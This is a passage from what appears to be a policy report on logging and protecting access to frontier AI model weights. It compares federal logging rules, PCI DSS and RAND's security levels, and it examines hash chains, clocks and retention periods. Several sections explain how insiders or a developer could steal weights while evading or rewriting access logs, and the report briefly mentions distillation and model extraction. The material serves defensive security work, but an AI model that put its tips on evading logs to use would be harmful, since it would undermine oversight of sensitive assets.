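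RAND's summary of SL4 adds confidential computing, where available, which uses hardware to isolate a program's memory from the rest of the machine while the program runs. This hardware can usually issue a signed statement of which software it started, which is better evidence than a log written by the software itself.

### Transfers inside a training cluster

The largest models don't fit on one machine during training, so training splits them across many. These machines constantly exchange weights and updates to the weights. When one fails, its replacement may copy the current weights from another machine's memory, because that can be faster than loading them from storage. In reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error, the cluster also repeatedly sends updated weights to the machines that generate the model's attempts.

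Copying weights from one machine's memory to another's does not open a file. On many clusters, the network card writes directly into the receiving machine's memory without involving the operating system, so the operating system's logs contain little about the transfer.

The general provisions that come closest to covering these routes are M-21-31's provision for network flow logs, at criticality level 0, and activity (b) in M-26-14. A flow log records the addresses of the two machines, the times of the connection and the amount of data transferred. It can show that two machines exchanged 300 gigabytes, but not whether the data were weights or training data. Volume is weak evidence that weights were copied, because machines in a training cluster exchange huge amounts of data all day.

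M-21-31's row for virtualization systems has a more useful provision, at level 1. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and an administrator can move it from one physical machine to another while it runs. Young requires a record of each move and gives the source and target systems, the time and the authorization as examples of what to include. A running virtual machine's memory moves with it, so if it is serving a model, the entry records the weights moving from one physical machine's memory to another's.

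That row wouldn't apply to an ordinary training transfer, but its four fields would suit one. The developer could write an entry whenever a machine joins or leaves a job that holds weights, rather than for every exchange, and name the job and the account that started it. A job on 2,000 machines with 40 replacements a day would add 80 entries a day, one for each machine that leaves and one for each that joins. Any transfer of weights to a machine outside the job should trigger an alert.

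RAND lists tapping a cable as a possible way to capture weights in transit, and no log on the machine at either end would reveal the tap. At SL2, RAND bars developers from sending readable weights over public or unencrypted channels. The log entry for each job should state whether the connection was encrypted, so that an investigator who finds a tap knows whether the data was readable.

### Local caches and crash files

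Loading a terabyte of weights over a network takes time, so a serving machine may keep a copy, called a cache, on its own disk and load from it after a restart. If the machine loads the model from storage once and then restarts 30 times, the storage log records only one of the 31 loads. The log also doesn't record anyone who reads the cached copy directly.

Crash files can also expose weights without anyone intending it. When a program fails, the operating system can save the contents of its memory to disk so engineers can find the fault. If weights were passing through the machine's main memory at the time, some of them end up in the file. Accelerator memory normally goes into a separate crash file, and only if someone has turned that feature on. Engineers may then copy these files to the systems they use for debugging, which are often less secure than the serving machine.

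RAND calls this problem "Additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data." It includes backups, researchers' local copies and forgotten training checkpoints. RAND cites the example of Uber, which kept backups of user data in a less secure environment that attackers exploited.

PCI DSS covers cached copies best, because requirement 10.2.1.1, reworded for weights, applies to them in the same way as to the original. In M-21-31, the operating system rows include "File and Object Access" at level 0, which also covers cached copies. But auditing every file on a busy server would produce an enormous log, so administrators usually choose which folders to include, and they would have to know about the cache to include it. For crashes, M-21-31 has a level 1 row on web applications that lists the processes and applications involved. An investigator could learn from that row which program failed, but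 not what the crash file contained or who opened it later.

The extra record should follow each cached copy and crash file from creation to deletion and list its size, its location and every account that read it. Crash files from machines that load weights should count as weights until someone has checked them.

A developer also has to find copies it doesn't know about. At SL2, RAND requires either a mechanism that prevents unapproved copies or regular searches of the network for them. Each search should leave a dated record of the machines it covered, the machines it left out, and what it found. An outside reviewer could learn a lot from the most recent record, especially from the list of machines left out.

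### Derived copies under new names

Developers often make new models from existing ones. Fine-tuning trains a model further on a narrower set of examples. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. Compression stores each weight with less precision. In each case, a program reads the original weights and writes a new file, usually with a new name and perhaps in a different storage area.

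A log may be complete and still mislead a reviewer. Suppose a program reads the final checkpoint of model A on Monday and saves a compressed version as "test-small-3", which five engineers download on Tuesday. A reviewer who checks the log for who read model A that week will find only the program. The log also records the five downloads, but nothing connects them with model A.

The file hashes in M-21-31 don't help with a compressed copy, and a record of activity (c) in M-26-14 would identify the item only as "test-small-3". The closest provision may be the model-lineage record that Barmettler lists in his summary of CISA's Logging Reference Architecture. Recording lineage is the right approach, but a general note of a model's origin would be inadequate if it omitted intermediate copies.

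A derived copy needs its own log entry when a program creates it. The entry should name every parent model, the method, the job and who started it, and the location and size of the result. The new file should also inherit the parent's security label automatically, so that later reads count as reads of frontier weights. If the developer offers fine-tuning as a service, the entry should also name the customer who ordered the job, even though the customer never receives the file.

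RAND's advice on compression is a good starting point for deciding which copies count as weights. RAND notes that models still perform decently at four bits per weight, and it advises developers to assume that size when they set limits, even if their own copy is more precise. A four-bit copy is half the size of one stored at one byte per weight. Some models are also built from many specialized parts, only some of which are used on any given input. RAND warns that a portion of such a model, perhaps 25 percent, might provide dangerous capabilities.

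It would be safer to treat every file computed from the weights as weights until the security team exempts it. The team could exempt a small adjustment file, for instance, but later merging that file into the base model would produce a full copy, which would need its own entry.

### Server management controllers

Most data-center servers contain a second, much smaller computer called a management controller. Administrators use it to switch the server on and off, view its screen remotely, choose which disk it starts from and update its firmware, the built-in software that runs before the operating system. Although the controller holds no weights, someone who controls it may be able to take over the whole machine, including weights cached on its disks, without signing in to the operating system that keeps the logs.

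RAND includes server hardware and firmware under supply chain attacks and doesn't list controllers as a separate route. It cites firmware flaws in millions of data-center servers that became known after a breach of the hardware maker Gigabyte.

At level 0, M-21-31 requires agencies to record the firmware's version, manufacturer, creation date and installation date for each operating system. An agency can tell from these that somebody changed the firmware, but not who signed in to the controller. PCI DSS 10.2.1.2, which covers administrators' actions, is better because a controller can reasonably be considered a "system component" under the parent requirement. In M-26-14, activity (e) covers adding, removing or modifying endpoints, which could include a firmware update but not someone watching the screen remotely.

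An ordinary log would show a restart and perhaps a gap while the usual operating system was not running, but machines restart for many harmless reasons. The useful evidence is in the controller's log, which can often hold only a few entries. Developers should send the controller's records of sign-ins, remote-screen sessions, firmware updates and changes of startup disk to a central log and match each one to an approved maintenance job.

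### Cloud-provider and maintenance staff

A developer that rents computers depends on people it doesn't employ. The provider's engineers run the software underneath the rented machines, and technicians, who may work for the hardware manufacturer, replace failed parts. A partner may also hold the weights directly. In October 2023, OpenAI said it did not distribute its proprietary, unreleased weights outside OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. The statement is three years old, but under the arrangement it describes, both companies would need to keep records.

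*Requirement 10* is the clearest of the texts about the provider's engineers, because it gives providers of support or maintenance as an example of the third parties it covers. M-26-14 also covers outside operators, but neither text solves the practical problem. The customer's logs don't reach the layer where the provider's engineers work, so an engineer's access there might leave no trace in anything the customer can read.

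One entry in M-21-31 covers access by a cloud provider's own staff. The Google row includes the "Access Transparency Audit Log," which records what Google's staff do with customers' content. The rows for Amazon and Microsoft's Azure list nothing similar. As with storage logs, an agency's obligations under the memorandum depended on which provider it had chosen.

A provider can also have vendors of its own. RAND cites the 2022 breach of Okta, a company that manages sign-ins for other businesses. The intruders got in through a vendor with access to Okta's systems, and the breach gave them access to 366 companies.

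The developer's contract should therefore entitle it to a record of every time the provider's staff access its machines or data, including the reason, the repair or support request and an identifier for the person. Physical visits need their own entries, showing who came, which machines they worked on and the serial numbers of any parts they replaced.

RAND requires a log of data-center visitors at SL2. It treats standard cloud providers as meeting the related requirement for guarded buildings, so a developer can meet that requirement by renting from one. The provider would then hold the visitor log, and the developer would need a right to see it. The log should include people whose work does not involve computers. RAND describes attackers who posed as overnight janitors at a London bank and installed devices that record keystrokes.

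### Removed drives

When technicians replace a failed disk in a storage server or serving machine, the old disk may still contain weights when it leaves the building. RAND notes that several companies have failed to destroy the data on drives they threw away.

How much of a model someone could get by taking a disk depends on the system. A large storage service usually spreads each file over many disks, so one disk contains only fragments. A serving machine with a cache may have the whole model on a single disk. A 20-terabyte disk has room for 19 copies of a 1.05-terabyte model. Encryption protects the data only if the key isn't on the same disk or otherwise available to whoever takes the disk.

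M-21-31 comes closer to naming the removal of a disk than any other route in this section. For Windows, macOS and Linux, it requires a record of the "Installation or Removal of Storage Volumes or Removeable Media," at level 0. However, a repair and a theft would produce much the same entry, and if the machine was off at the time, the entry might show only that a disk was missing at the next start. Activity (e) in M-26-14 refers to endpoints, and a disk inside a server isn't obviously one. PCI DSS covers physical media under Requirement 9, separately from its logging rule.

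There is no history of the disk after it leaves the machine. The developer should track each disk by serial number from installation to destruction, recording who removed it, who held it and whether its contents were encrypted. The record should also link the disk to the machine's cache history. Otherwise an investigator who had the serial number of a missing disk could not find out which models were on it.

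### How far "file and object access" stretches

A defender of the federal rules could argue that they already cover most of these routes. M-21-31 requires logs of "File and Object Access" on every major operating system. Activity (c) in M-26-14 is broader and covers any object, resource or data, which would surely include weights in memory.

A strict assessor could argue that one program reading another's memory is a file or object access in the ordinary technical sense. Windows treats a running program as an "object" whose use the system can audit, and Linux presents a program's memory as a file.

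The reply works in practice only if a normal logging setup would produce an entry showing that weights were involved.

| Route | Does the clause apply on a broad reading? | Would a normal setup produce an entry? | Would the entry identify the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory after a load | Arguably | Rarely | No |
| Transfers in a cluster | Only if all memory counts as an object | No, apart from network records | No |
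| Local caches | Yes | If administrators audit the folder | Usually, by file name |
| Crash files | Yes | If administrators audit the folder | Not usually |
| Derived copies | Yes | Yes, if storage logging is on | Only with a lineage record |
| Management controllers | Doubtful | Not in the server's own logs | No |
| Provider and maintenance staff | Yes, if they open files | Not in the customer's logs | Depends on the provider |
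| Removed drives | No, but a separate clause covers removal | Usually, if the machine is on | No |

The clause works for caches if the developer knows where they are, and partly works for crash files and derived copies. For the other routes, a developer could turn on every standard setting, truthfully report that it logs file and object access, and still have no useful record. An assessor would also struggle to fail a company for not logging memory access, because the rule never mentions memory.

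Vought's wording is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on particular settings. An agency that couldn't identify who had copied a model from computer memory would have a gap under activity (c). But each agency plans its own logging beyond the minimum, and an agency that has never considered memory as a route to the weights is unlikely to test for it. A developer that uses M-26-14 as a benchmark should name the routes in its logging plan.

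### Measuring what leaves the network

Even when there is no file event to log, a developer can measure how much data leaves the machines that hold weights. Most files that engineers send out are tiny compared with a frontier model. Measuring volume at the edge of the network doesn't require identifying the weights, so it works equally well for a compressed copy, a crash file or data taken from memory.

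The time needed to send a model's weights depends on the model's size and the speed of the connection. A model of 1.05 trillion weights at one byte each is 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. Sending it takes 840 seconds (14 minutes) at 10 gigabits per second, or 84,000 seconds (about 23 hours) at 100 megabits per second. The table adds the four-bit version. It also adds a copy one-tenth the original size, because RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than its size in memory. The last column uses a limit that RAND gives as an example.

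| Amount sent | 10 Gbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 400 KB per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 TB (one byte per weight) | 14 minutes | 23 hours | 300 years |
| 525 GB (four bits per weight) | 7 minutes | 12 hours | 150 years |
| 105 GB (one-tenth of the original) | 84 seconds | 2.3 hours | 30 years |

Monitoring without a bandwidth limit gives little protection on a fast connection. At 10 gigabits per second, a security team that took 20 minutes to respond to an alert would be too late to stop the weights from being copied. At 100 megabits per second, the team would have most of a day, or a couple of hours in the worst case.

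When Anthropic activated its stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards in May 2025, it announced that it had introduced preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth from the environments that hold its weights. It reasoned that because the weights are so large, a low enough limit makes theft slow and gives the company time to notice. To rely on the company's own account, an outside reviewer would need to know the limit, which connections it covers, who can raise it and how often anyone has.

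RAND describes a stricter version for researchers who need to run their own code on the weights. At SL3, one option is a secure environment whose total output per year is less than, for example, 1 percent of the size of the weights. For the model above, that is 10.5 gigabytes a year. A limit of 400 kilobytes an hour allows about 3.5 gigabytes a year, well below that cap. But if the useful part of the model is only 105 gigabytes, 1 percent is about 1 gigabyte, and the hourly limit would have to fall to 120 kilobytes.

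RAND also suggests that each approved researcher could have a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte, with a cap on the number of accounts, such as 50. At that rate, one researcher would need 87 years to send out the full model, but 50 accounts together could send 600 gigabytes a year, which is more than the entire four-bit version and far above the 1 percent limit. A developer that uses quotas therefore has to add up the output of all accounts over months and keep the totals in its weight-access records.

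The flow logs and load-balancer byte counts in M-21-31, along with activities (b) and (i) in M-26-14, supply much of the raw data for this. Neither federal memorandum sets a limit or requires anyone to keep a running total for a particular group of machines.

The method can't detect a disk carried out in someone's bag, a copy that stays within the network, or a provider's engineer working on the far side of the meter. It also works poorly on machines that answer customers, because they send out data all day. A service that sends 10,000 responses a second at 2 kilobytes each sends about 1.7 terabytes a day, which is more than the size of the whole model. On these machines, the developer should send customer responses over a separate path that carries only the model's output, and apply the strict limit to all other traffic.

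### Copying through the public interface

Distillation copies what a model can do without copying its weights. Someone sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains a new model to give similar ones. The new model has its own weights, which may differ from the original's in number and arrangement. The person doing this never accesses the original weights, so even a complete record of weight access cannot show it.

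RAND lists distillation among its AI-specific attacks, along with the related attack of model extraction, which aims to work out the weights from the model's answers. It cites a study that partly succeeded, recovering one component of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrices, through ordinary customer access. RAND's experts disagreed about whether extraction could go much further, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible. Here too, the log would record only the serving program's normal access to the weights.

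A weight-access log can reasonably exclude API customers (people and companies that send queries to a model from their own software), just as *Requirement 10* excludes cardholders. Their billions of queries would make the few thousand entries that matter hard to find.

The comparison with payment cards fails for API customers, who can learn about the whole model by sending a million well-chosen queries and may learn enough to build a competing one. A cardholder learns nothing about anyone else's card by making purchases. The developer therefore needs a separate usage record that shows the account, the number of queries and the amount of output. At SL3, RAND calls for developers to limit the number of queries from one set of credentials and monitor for malicious ones, which they can't do without such a record.

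M-21-31 is more useful here than the payment-card rule because its level 1 row for web applications requires logging the contents of both requests and responses. An agency that ran a public model under that row would keep the same text that a distiller collects. Those logs would help an investigation, but they would also contain customers' private conversations, so a developer might prefer to record only the number and size of requests and responses for most accounts.

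Someone could also build a similar model by stealing the developer's methods. A later RAND report extends its framework from weights to "algorithmic insights", the knowledge of how to design and train a model well, and identifies 44 ways to attack these insights. It concludes that they are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across an organization. An engineer can memorize some of them, and the closest equivalent to an access log would be a record of who attended which meeting.

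## Protecting logs against alteration and gaps

Suppose the researcher who downloaded the final checkpoint at 02:14 has a friend who administers the logs. The friend could change the account name in all 100 entries to the serving program's, or delete the entries. The friend could also have switched off read logging for that storage area at 02:10 and switched it back on at 02:30, so that the download was never logged.

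Alterations and gaps need different defenses. Comparing the log with an earlier copy or hash, if one survives, reveals a changed or deleted entry. That comparison can't reveal an event the log never recorded. To find one, someone has to notice that the log stopped receiving entries or that another system recorded the same activity.

| Failure | M-21-31 | PCI DSS 4.0.1 | M-26-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
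| Someone changes an entry | Access controls; hash checks on closed files throughout retention | 10.3.2, no modification by individuals; 10.3.4, alerts on changes | No check in the minimum; regular hashing at maturity Level 3 |
| Someone deletes an entry | The same, plus prompt backup | 10.3.3, prompt backup; 10.3.4 | A retention period but no check; two-gate approval for retiring logs at Level 4 |
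| No system records the event | Monitored "traps" for broken data streams; alerts when logging stops | 10.2.1.6, a record of every stop; 10.7.2, detection of failed logging | A recommended comparison of log coverage with the asset inventory |

### Changed and deleted entries

M-21-31 has the fullest set of protections. It requires agencies to use cryptographic methods against tampering, forward entries to central systems in near real time, and promptly back up current log files, for example to a central server or to media that can't be overwritten. Agencies must also check log files against stored hashes, periodically and whenever someone opens a file, for as long as they keep the files.

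The hash checks apply only to finished log files. If a storage server starts a new log file every midnight, an entry written at 02:14 has no hash for almost 22 hours. During that time, a tamperer would still have to alter both the entry and its forwarded copy. Young also does not specify where agencies should keep the hashes. An administrator who can write to both the log and the list of hashes can edit an entry and update the file's hash so that every later check passes.

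PCI DSS relies more on access limits and alerts. Under the PCI Security Standards Council's requirement 10.3, only people with a job-related need may read the logs, and the company must prevent individuals from modifying them. The company must also promptly back up the logs to a central, internal log server or to media that is difficult to modify. Requirement 10.3.4, which WithPCI reproduces, adds change-detection software so that nobody can change existing log data without setting off an alert. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 10.3.4*, a compliance reference page, explains that the software should react when someone alters or removes stored entries, but not when the system adds new ones. Setting this up takes some care because the hash of a whole file changes every time the file grows.

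How often the software checks for changes also matters. Requirement 11.5.2, as given in WithPCI's *A change-detection mechanism (for example, file integrity monitoring tools) is deployed*, requires comparing critical files in general at least once a week. A developer that checked its weight-access records only weekly could learn of an edit six days after the checkpoint was taken.

Requirement 10.2.1.3 calls for a record of all access to the logs, which lets a company trace tampering to an account. But an administrator who controls both the logs and the access record can edit both, so the developer should keep the access record on a system with different administrators.

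M-26-14 puts integrity checks in its maturity model, which grades each system from 0 to 4, rather than in its minimum requirements. The only log-management requirement at Level 1 is "Logs are stored." Level 2 adds encryption of stored logs, which keeps outsiders from reading them but doesn't stop an administrator with the key from editing them. Level 3, which agencies must reach by July 6, 2027, requires regular hashing, but M-26-14 doesn't define "regularly" or specify who should hold the hashes. Level 4 has no deadline. It requires "two-gate approvals" for retiring logs, which presumably means two separate sign-offs before disposal.

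According to Help Net Security, CISA's Logging Reference Architecture distinguishes searchable and retrievable data from immutable data, which nobody can change or delete, and lets agencies decide which records must be immutable. Barmettler writes that CISA expects agencies to preserve the provenance of their data from end to end, with integrity protections strong enough for the logs to serve as evidence. Federal News Network reported that CISA accepts agencies' need to control storage costs, as long as critical evidence stays available.

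Log entries for reads of a developer's most capable models are good candidates for immutable storage because they take up little space. A reviewer should ask what kind of lock the developer uses, since some storage services offer one that the customer's administrators can lift and another that nobody at the customer can lift until the retention period ends.

An immutable copy preserves only the data that reaches it. CISA warns agencies against relying on a SIEM, the software a security team uses to search and correlate logs, as their main log store. A SIEM often reformats entries as they arrive, and the reformatted version can become the only lasting one. If reformatting drops the file name from the record of someone reading the weights, a hash computed afterward will not reveal the omission. M-21-31 guards against this by requiring agencies to be able to replay the original log.

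The same caution applies to AI-written summaries. CISA treats AI outputs as derived data and tells agencies to preserve the link between each output and the original record. A developer could reasonably use a model to condense a million log entries a day for a reviewer, but would have to keep the original entries too.

### A hash chain on three entries

None of these rules prescribes a particular way of using hashes. One common method is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If e₂ is the text of the second entry, h₁ is the hash of the first, and H is the hash function, then the hash of the second entry is h₂ = H(e₂, h₁). Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry.

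The table shows a chain of three entries, with invented four-character hashes. Real ones are much longer, typically 64 characters.

| Entry | Text | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:13, serving program reads part-007 | 0000 | 4c1e |
| 2 | 02:14, researcher-17 downloads part-042 | 4c1e | 9a07 |
| 3 | 02:15, serving program reads part-008 | 9a07 | e35b |

Suppose the researcher's friend changes "researcher-17" to "serving program" in entry 2. Anyone who recomputes that entry's hash gets, say, 51d8 instead of 9a07. If the friend stores 51d8 as the new hash of entry 2, the mismatch moves to entry 3, which still contains 9a07.

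Deleting entry 2 is also detectable, because entry 3 would then follow an entry whose hash is 4c1e, which doesn't match the hash recorded in entry 3. But a tamperer could delete entry 3 undetected, because entries 1 and 2 would still form a valid chain. The same is true of any entries removed from the end of the log.

Someone who controls the whole chain can rebuild it. After editing entry 2, the friend writes 51d8 into entry 3 and computes a new hash for that entry, perhaps 0bf2. All three entries are now consistent. An ordinary laptop can recompute a million hashes in seconds, so making the chain longer adds hardly any protection. Only a person who kept the original final hash, e35b, can tell that the log has changed.

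For that reason, the developer should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside its control. The interval matters because anyone who controls the log can still rewrite entries made since the last hash was sent. If hashes are sent every hour on the hour, a thief who starts a 15-minute copy just after one is sent would have about 45 minutes to edit the log before the next.

Sending the holder a hash every five minutes would produce 105,120 hashes a year. At 32 bytes each, they would take up about 3.4 megabytes, and the holder could not learn from them which accounts read which files.

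A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, makes individual entries easier to check. The system hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left at the top. To confirm that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries, a reviewer who has the top hash needs only about 20 other hashes. With a simple chain, the reviewer would need every later entry, or at least a hash of each one's text.

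FOSS Force's *Beyond Syslog* (2026) describes immudb, an open-source database that stores records in an append-only tree of this kind. The article's example is an online shop that needs trustworthy records of orders and refunds. It says ordinary logs and databases are inadequate for this because a privileged administrator can edit or delete them, whereas immudb lets administrators prove that past records are intact. A customer in a dispute with the shop would also need a top hash saved outside the shop's control before the dispute began, since the shop runs the database and could gain from a false record.

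Hash chains and hash trees cannot reveal an event that was never logged. If read logging was off at 02:14, a read at that time would be missing from the log, but every hash would still be correct.

### Clocks

Otherwise accurate log entries can mislead investigators if the clocks used to timestamp them are out of sync. If the key service's clock runs five minutes slow, a routine load looks like a key request with no matching read, followed by a read with no key request. Both are meant to be warning signs, and staff who see them thousands of times a day will stop checking them.

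A tamperer can also set the storage server's clock back by a week before downloading a checkpoint, so that the log dates the download to a week that reviewers may already have examined.

The provisions on time are fairly strong. Young prescribes a single timestamp format, precise to the millisecond, and names a GPS clock as the reference. An agency that can't use GPS must use NIST's authenticated time service, and it may use public, unauthenticated time servers only as a last resort. According to Motadata, a software vendor, PCI DSS requirement 10.6 requires designated time servers, a controlled external time source and protected time settings. The protected settings are the best defense against someone who turns a clock back.

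M-26-14 requires each log to have a consistently accurate timestamp, and requires agencies to synchronize their networks to a traceable time source of their choice. It encourages them, where feasible, to choose one traceable to the US Naval Observatory or NIST. This standard is adequate for matching logs against each other. Weight-access records can be matched without millisecond accuracy, provided that the clocks on the storage service, the key service and the serving machines agree to within a second or so.

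A hash chain partly protects against false dates because it fixes the order of entries. For example, a read dated September 24 would stand out if it directly followed an entry dated October 1.

Lodged hashes can also show roughly when entries were added to the log, without relying on the developer's clocks. The outside party returns a signed receipt showing when each hash arrived, and the developer adds the receipt to the log as a new entry. If one receipt is dated 02:10 and the next is dated 02:15, the entries between the first receipt and the second hash must have joined the chain during those five minutes.

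### Events that never reach the log

Logging can stop because an administrator turns it off, a program crashes or a network link fails. M-21-31 requires agencies to verify that logging is active and to set traps, Young's term for monitors that detect a break in a stream of log data. If logging stops unexpectedly, whoever is responsible for monitoring must be alerted in near real time and must promptly investigate and correct the cause. From the second-highest tier up, both the agency component's security team and the agency's top-level team should watch the traps, so a dishonest administrator would have to deceive both.

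An administrator could exploit the word "unexpectedly" by scheduling maintenance, which would make the stop expected. PCI DSS 10.2.1.6 is better here because it requires a record of every stop and pause, planned or not.

PCI DSS also covers failures of the security controls it requires. The critical controls listed in WithPCI's *Failures of critical security control systems are detected, alerted, and addressed promptly* (requirement 10.7.2) include logging, change detection and the mechanisms for reviewing logs. A company must therefore notice if its log review tool fails, even while logging continues. The requirement sets no time limit for "promptly", and a rule for model weights would need one measured in minutes.

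A complete stop in logging is easier to detect than a partial one. If a storage service normally logs a million reads a day and an administrator disables logging for one storage area, the theft of a checkpoint from that area might leave 100 reads unrecorded. No monitor of overall volume would detect that 0.01 percent drop. The developer needs a separate monitor for each storage area that holds weights, as well as an alert for changes to the logging setting.

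Serial numbers would help find entries lost on the way to the central log. If the storage service numbers its entries and the central log receives 1041 and 1043, 1042 is missing. None of the rules requires serial numbers. M-21-31 calls for a "unique event identifier" where possible but defines it per event type, so it seems to be a code for a kind of event, not a running count.

In M-26-14, Vought says that agencies should use their inventories of hardware and software to check whether the logs cover all their technology. This can expose a server that has never sent an entry, but not one that is also missing from the inventory. CISA's architecture adds regular validation. Help Net Security reports that one of the architecture's checklists covers whether an agency can detect when its logging has degraded. CISA also wants agencies to treat logging systems as "a security-critical capability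 whose compromise can blind detection."

Scarfone and Souppaya's draft for NIST leaves each organization to decide what should happen when log generation fails. For model weights, the strictest response is to refuse all reads until logging resumes, but that could take a commercial model offline if many servers needed to restart during the failure. A developer could instead refuse reads by people, let the serving program keep reading the weights on its usual machines, and send an alert. A thief could still get in through the serving program's account, but employees couldn't use a logging failure to hide downloads made under their own names.

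### When reviewers are checking the developer itself

The integrity provisions mostly protect an organization from intruders and individual employees. The PCI Security Standards Council explains the ban on modifying logs by describing a malicious individual who enters the network and tries to hide the traces. Its rules protect logs from modifications "by individuals" and call for backing them up to an "internal" server. M-21-31 covers unauthorized changes, which do not include changes that a company's own management authorizes.

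An outside reviewer of weight security has to consider that possibility. A developer might want to conceal a theft shortly before a product launch, or to hide that forty people had read a checkpoint after telling a regulator that only twelve had. Gaps can also be accidental. An engineer might exclude a storage area because it fills the log with noise, then forget to restore logging when somebody later puts a frontier checkpoint there. The log would look the same to the reviewer in either case.

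The payment-card industry has less reason to worry about a dishonest merchant because card theft leaves evidence outside the merchant's own records. When thieves use stolen cards, banks see the fraudulent charges and can work out which merchant the affected customers had in common. Stolen weights may leave no such evidence, since a thief can run the model in private for years. The developer's own log may be the only record of the theft.

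A developer that controls its logging can defeat every internal hash. It can filter out entries before hashing them, or edit the log and recompute the hash chain. It can also keep two chains, one complete and one cleaned, and submit hashes of the cleaned one.

Sending hashes of the log to an outside reviewer at regular intervals partly protects against alteration and gaps. Once a hash has left the developer's control, the developer cannot change or remove the entries it covers without detection. A reviewer who expects a hash every five minutes will also notice when none arrives. If there are several reviewers, they should compare the hashes they receive, because a developer could otherwise send each of them hashes from a different version of the log.

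A lodged hash reveals that entries are missing, but restoring them requires a copy held outside the developer. The developer could deposit its weight-access records in encrypted form and keep the key until it is needed for an investigation, which would protect employees' names and file locations.

| Provision | Against the developer itself | Outside anchor needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing of log files (M-21-31; M-26-14 Level 3) | Fails alone, because the developer can recompute the hashes | A third party receives the latest hash every few minutes |
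| Alerts on changed log data (PCI DSS 10.3.4) | Fails alone, because the alerts go to the developer's staff | The same lodged hashes |
| Backup of logs (PCI DSS 10.3.3; M-21-31) | Fails if the developer controls the backup | An encrypted copy outside the company |
| Records of log access and of logging stops (PCI DSS 10.2.1.3 and 10.2.1.6) | Survive in part, because a cover-up involves more people and more entries | Lodged hashes that cover these records too |
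| Accurate time (all three rules) | Fails alone, because the developer sets its own clocks | Dated receipts for the lodged hashes |
| Traps and failure alerts (M-21-31; PCI DSS 10.7.2) | Survive in part, since they still catch accidents | A third party that notices missing hashes |
| Two-gate approval (M-26-14 Level 4) | Fails if both approvers work for the developer | An outsider gives one of the approvals |
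| Comparison with the inventory (M-26-14) | Survives if the reviewer can check the inventory | Purchase or rental records from suppliers |
| Tests of whether logging works (PCI DSS 11.4.1 guidance) | Survive if the reviewer chooses the tests | A tester who does not report to the developer |

The last row matters most for events that the developer never logged, because lodged hashes can't reveal them. In its guidance on penetration testing, in which hired experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, the Council suggests that companies consider testing whether their logging works. It allows a qualified employee to do the testing if the tester is organizationally independent. Using an employee is reasonable for finding faults, but it isn't an adequate check on the employer.

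A reviewer could instead watch an employee read a few bytes of a checkpoint, then look for the entry in the log. If a log misses 1 percent of reads at random, 100 test reads have a 63 percent chance of exposing at least one gap, and 300 have a 95 percent chance. These odds don't apply if the omissions aren't random. A developer that leaves one account out of the log could pass every test of the other accounts, so the reviewer should choose the account, the file and the time, and give little notice.

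A reviewer needs records from somebody else to find a download that the developer deliberately kept out of its log. If the developer rents its storage, the provider has its own logs and bills. Amazon's CloudTrail, for example, can issue signed hourly digests of its log files, and the customer doesn't hold the signing key. But the customer chooses whether CloudTrail records reads of stored files, and some large providers may not be entirely neutral because they have invested in the developers they host. A developer that owns its data centers may have no outside provider. Its reviewers would have to put their own meter on the outgoing network connection or depend on employees who are willing to report what they saw.

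## How long the records must be kept

A developer can protect a log entry against all tampering and still lose it through scheduled deletion. If the final checkpoint that the researcher downloaded on October 1, 2026, turns up on someone else's servers on October 29, 2027, investigators will want the 100 log entries from the night of the download. A developer that deletes its logs after one year will have erased them four weeks earlier. The minimum retention periods in M-26-14 and the payment-card standard would both have allowed that deletion.

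### The periods side by side

A retention period is the minimum time an organization must keep its log entries. Most of the rules also specify for how much of that time the entries must be ready for immediate use, because fast storage costs more than an archive.

| Rule | Ready for immediate use | Total |
|---|---|---|
| M-21-31, most logs | 12 months (active storage) | 30 months on the usual reading, the last 18 in cold storage |
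| M-21-31, Google Cloud logs | 6 months (active storage) | 24 months on the same reading |
| M-21-31, full packet capture | Not specified | 72 hours |
| PCI DSS 10.5.1 | The latest 3 months | 12 months |
| M-26-14, baseline | 6 months (searchable) | 12 months (retrievable) |
| SP 800-92, sample for high-impact systems | Not specified | 3 to 12 months |

In M-21-31, a log's criticality level does not affect how long an agency must keep it. M-21-31 sets the same retention period for changes to a spam filter's dictionary, at level 3, as for reads of cloud storage, at level 0. This helps explain how agencies ended up with so much data of doubtful use.

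Google Cloud logs have a shorter active period, for which Young gives no reason. The row for container cluster events has no period, because the retention column repeats the row's name. This looks like a copying mistake, but it matters because the row covers requests to a cluster's control software, which could show how an intruder reached a serving program.

NIST's *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* (SP 800-92, 2006) sorts systems by how much harm a security failure would do. Its sample retention periods are one to two weeks for low-impact systems, one to three months for moderate-impact systems and three to twelve months for high-impact systems. Frontier weights would belong in the high-impact group, since theft is the main worry. But NIST tells organizations not to adopt the sample values as they stand, and a developer that deletes all its records after three months would still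 be within the high-impact range.

The rules also define quick access differently. In M-21-31, active storage means storage that makes frequent use easy. "Searchable" in M-26-14 is stricter, because security tools must be able to run on the data without preparation. The PCI Security Standards Council is less strict and counts logs as "immediately available" if a company can restore them quickly from a backup.

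For older logs, Vought defines "retrievable" as usable after one or more preparation steps, such as moving data out of an archive, but sets no limit on how long those steps may take. NIST warned twenty years ago that loading archived logs from tape could slow an investigation significantly. A rule for weight-access records should limit retrieval time, perhaps to one working day.

### The 30-month reading of M-21-31

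Young never gives a total retention period. The table lists 12 months of active storage and 18 months of cold storage, and an agency could conceivably count both from the day of the event. The logs would then stay in active storage for 12 months and in cold storage for six more, for a total of 18 months.

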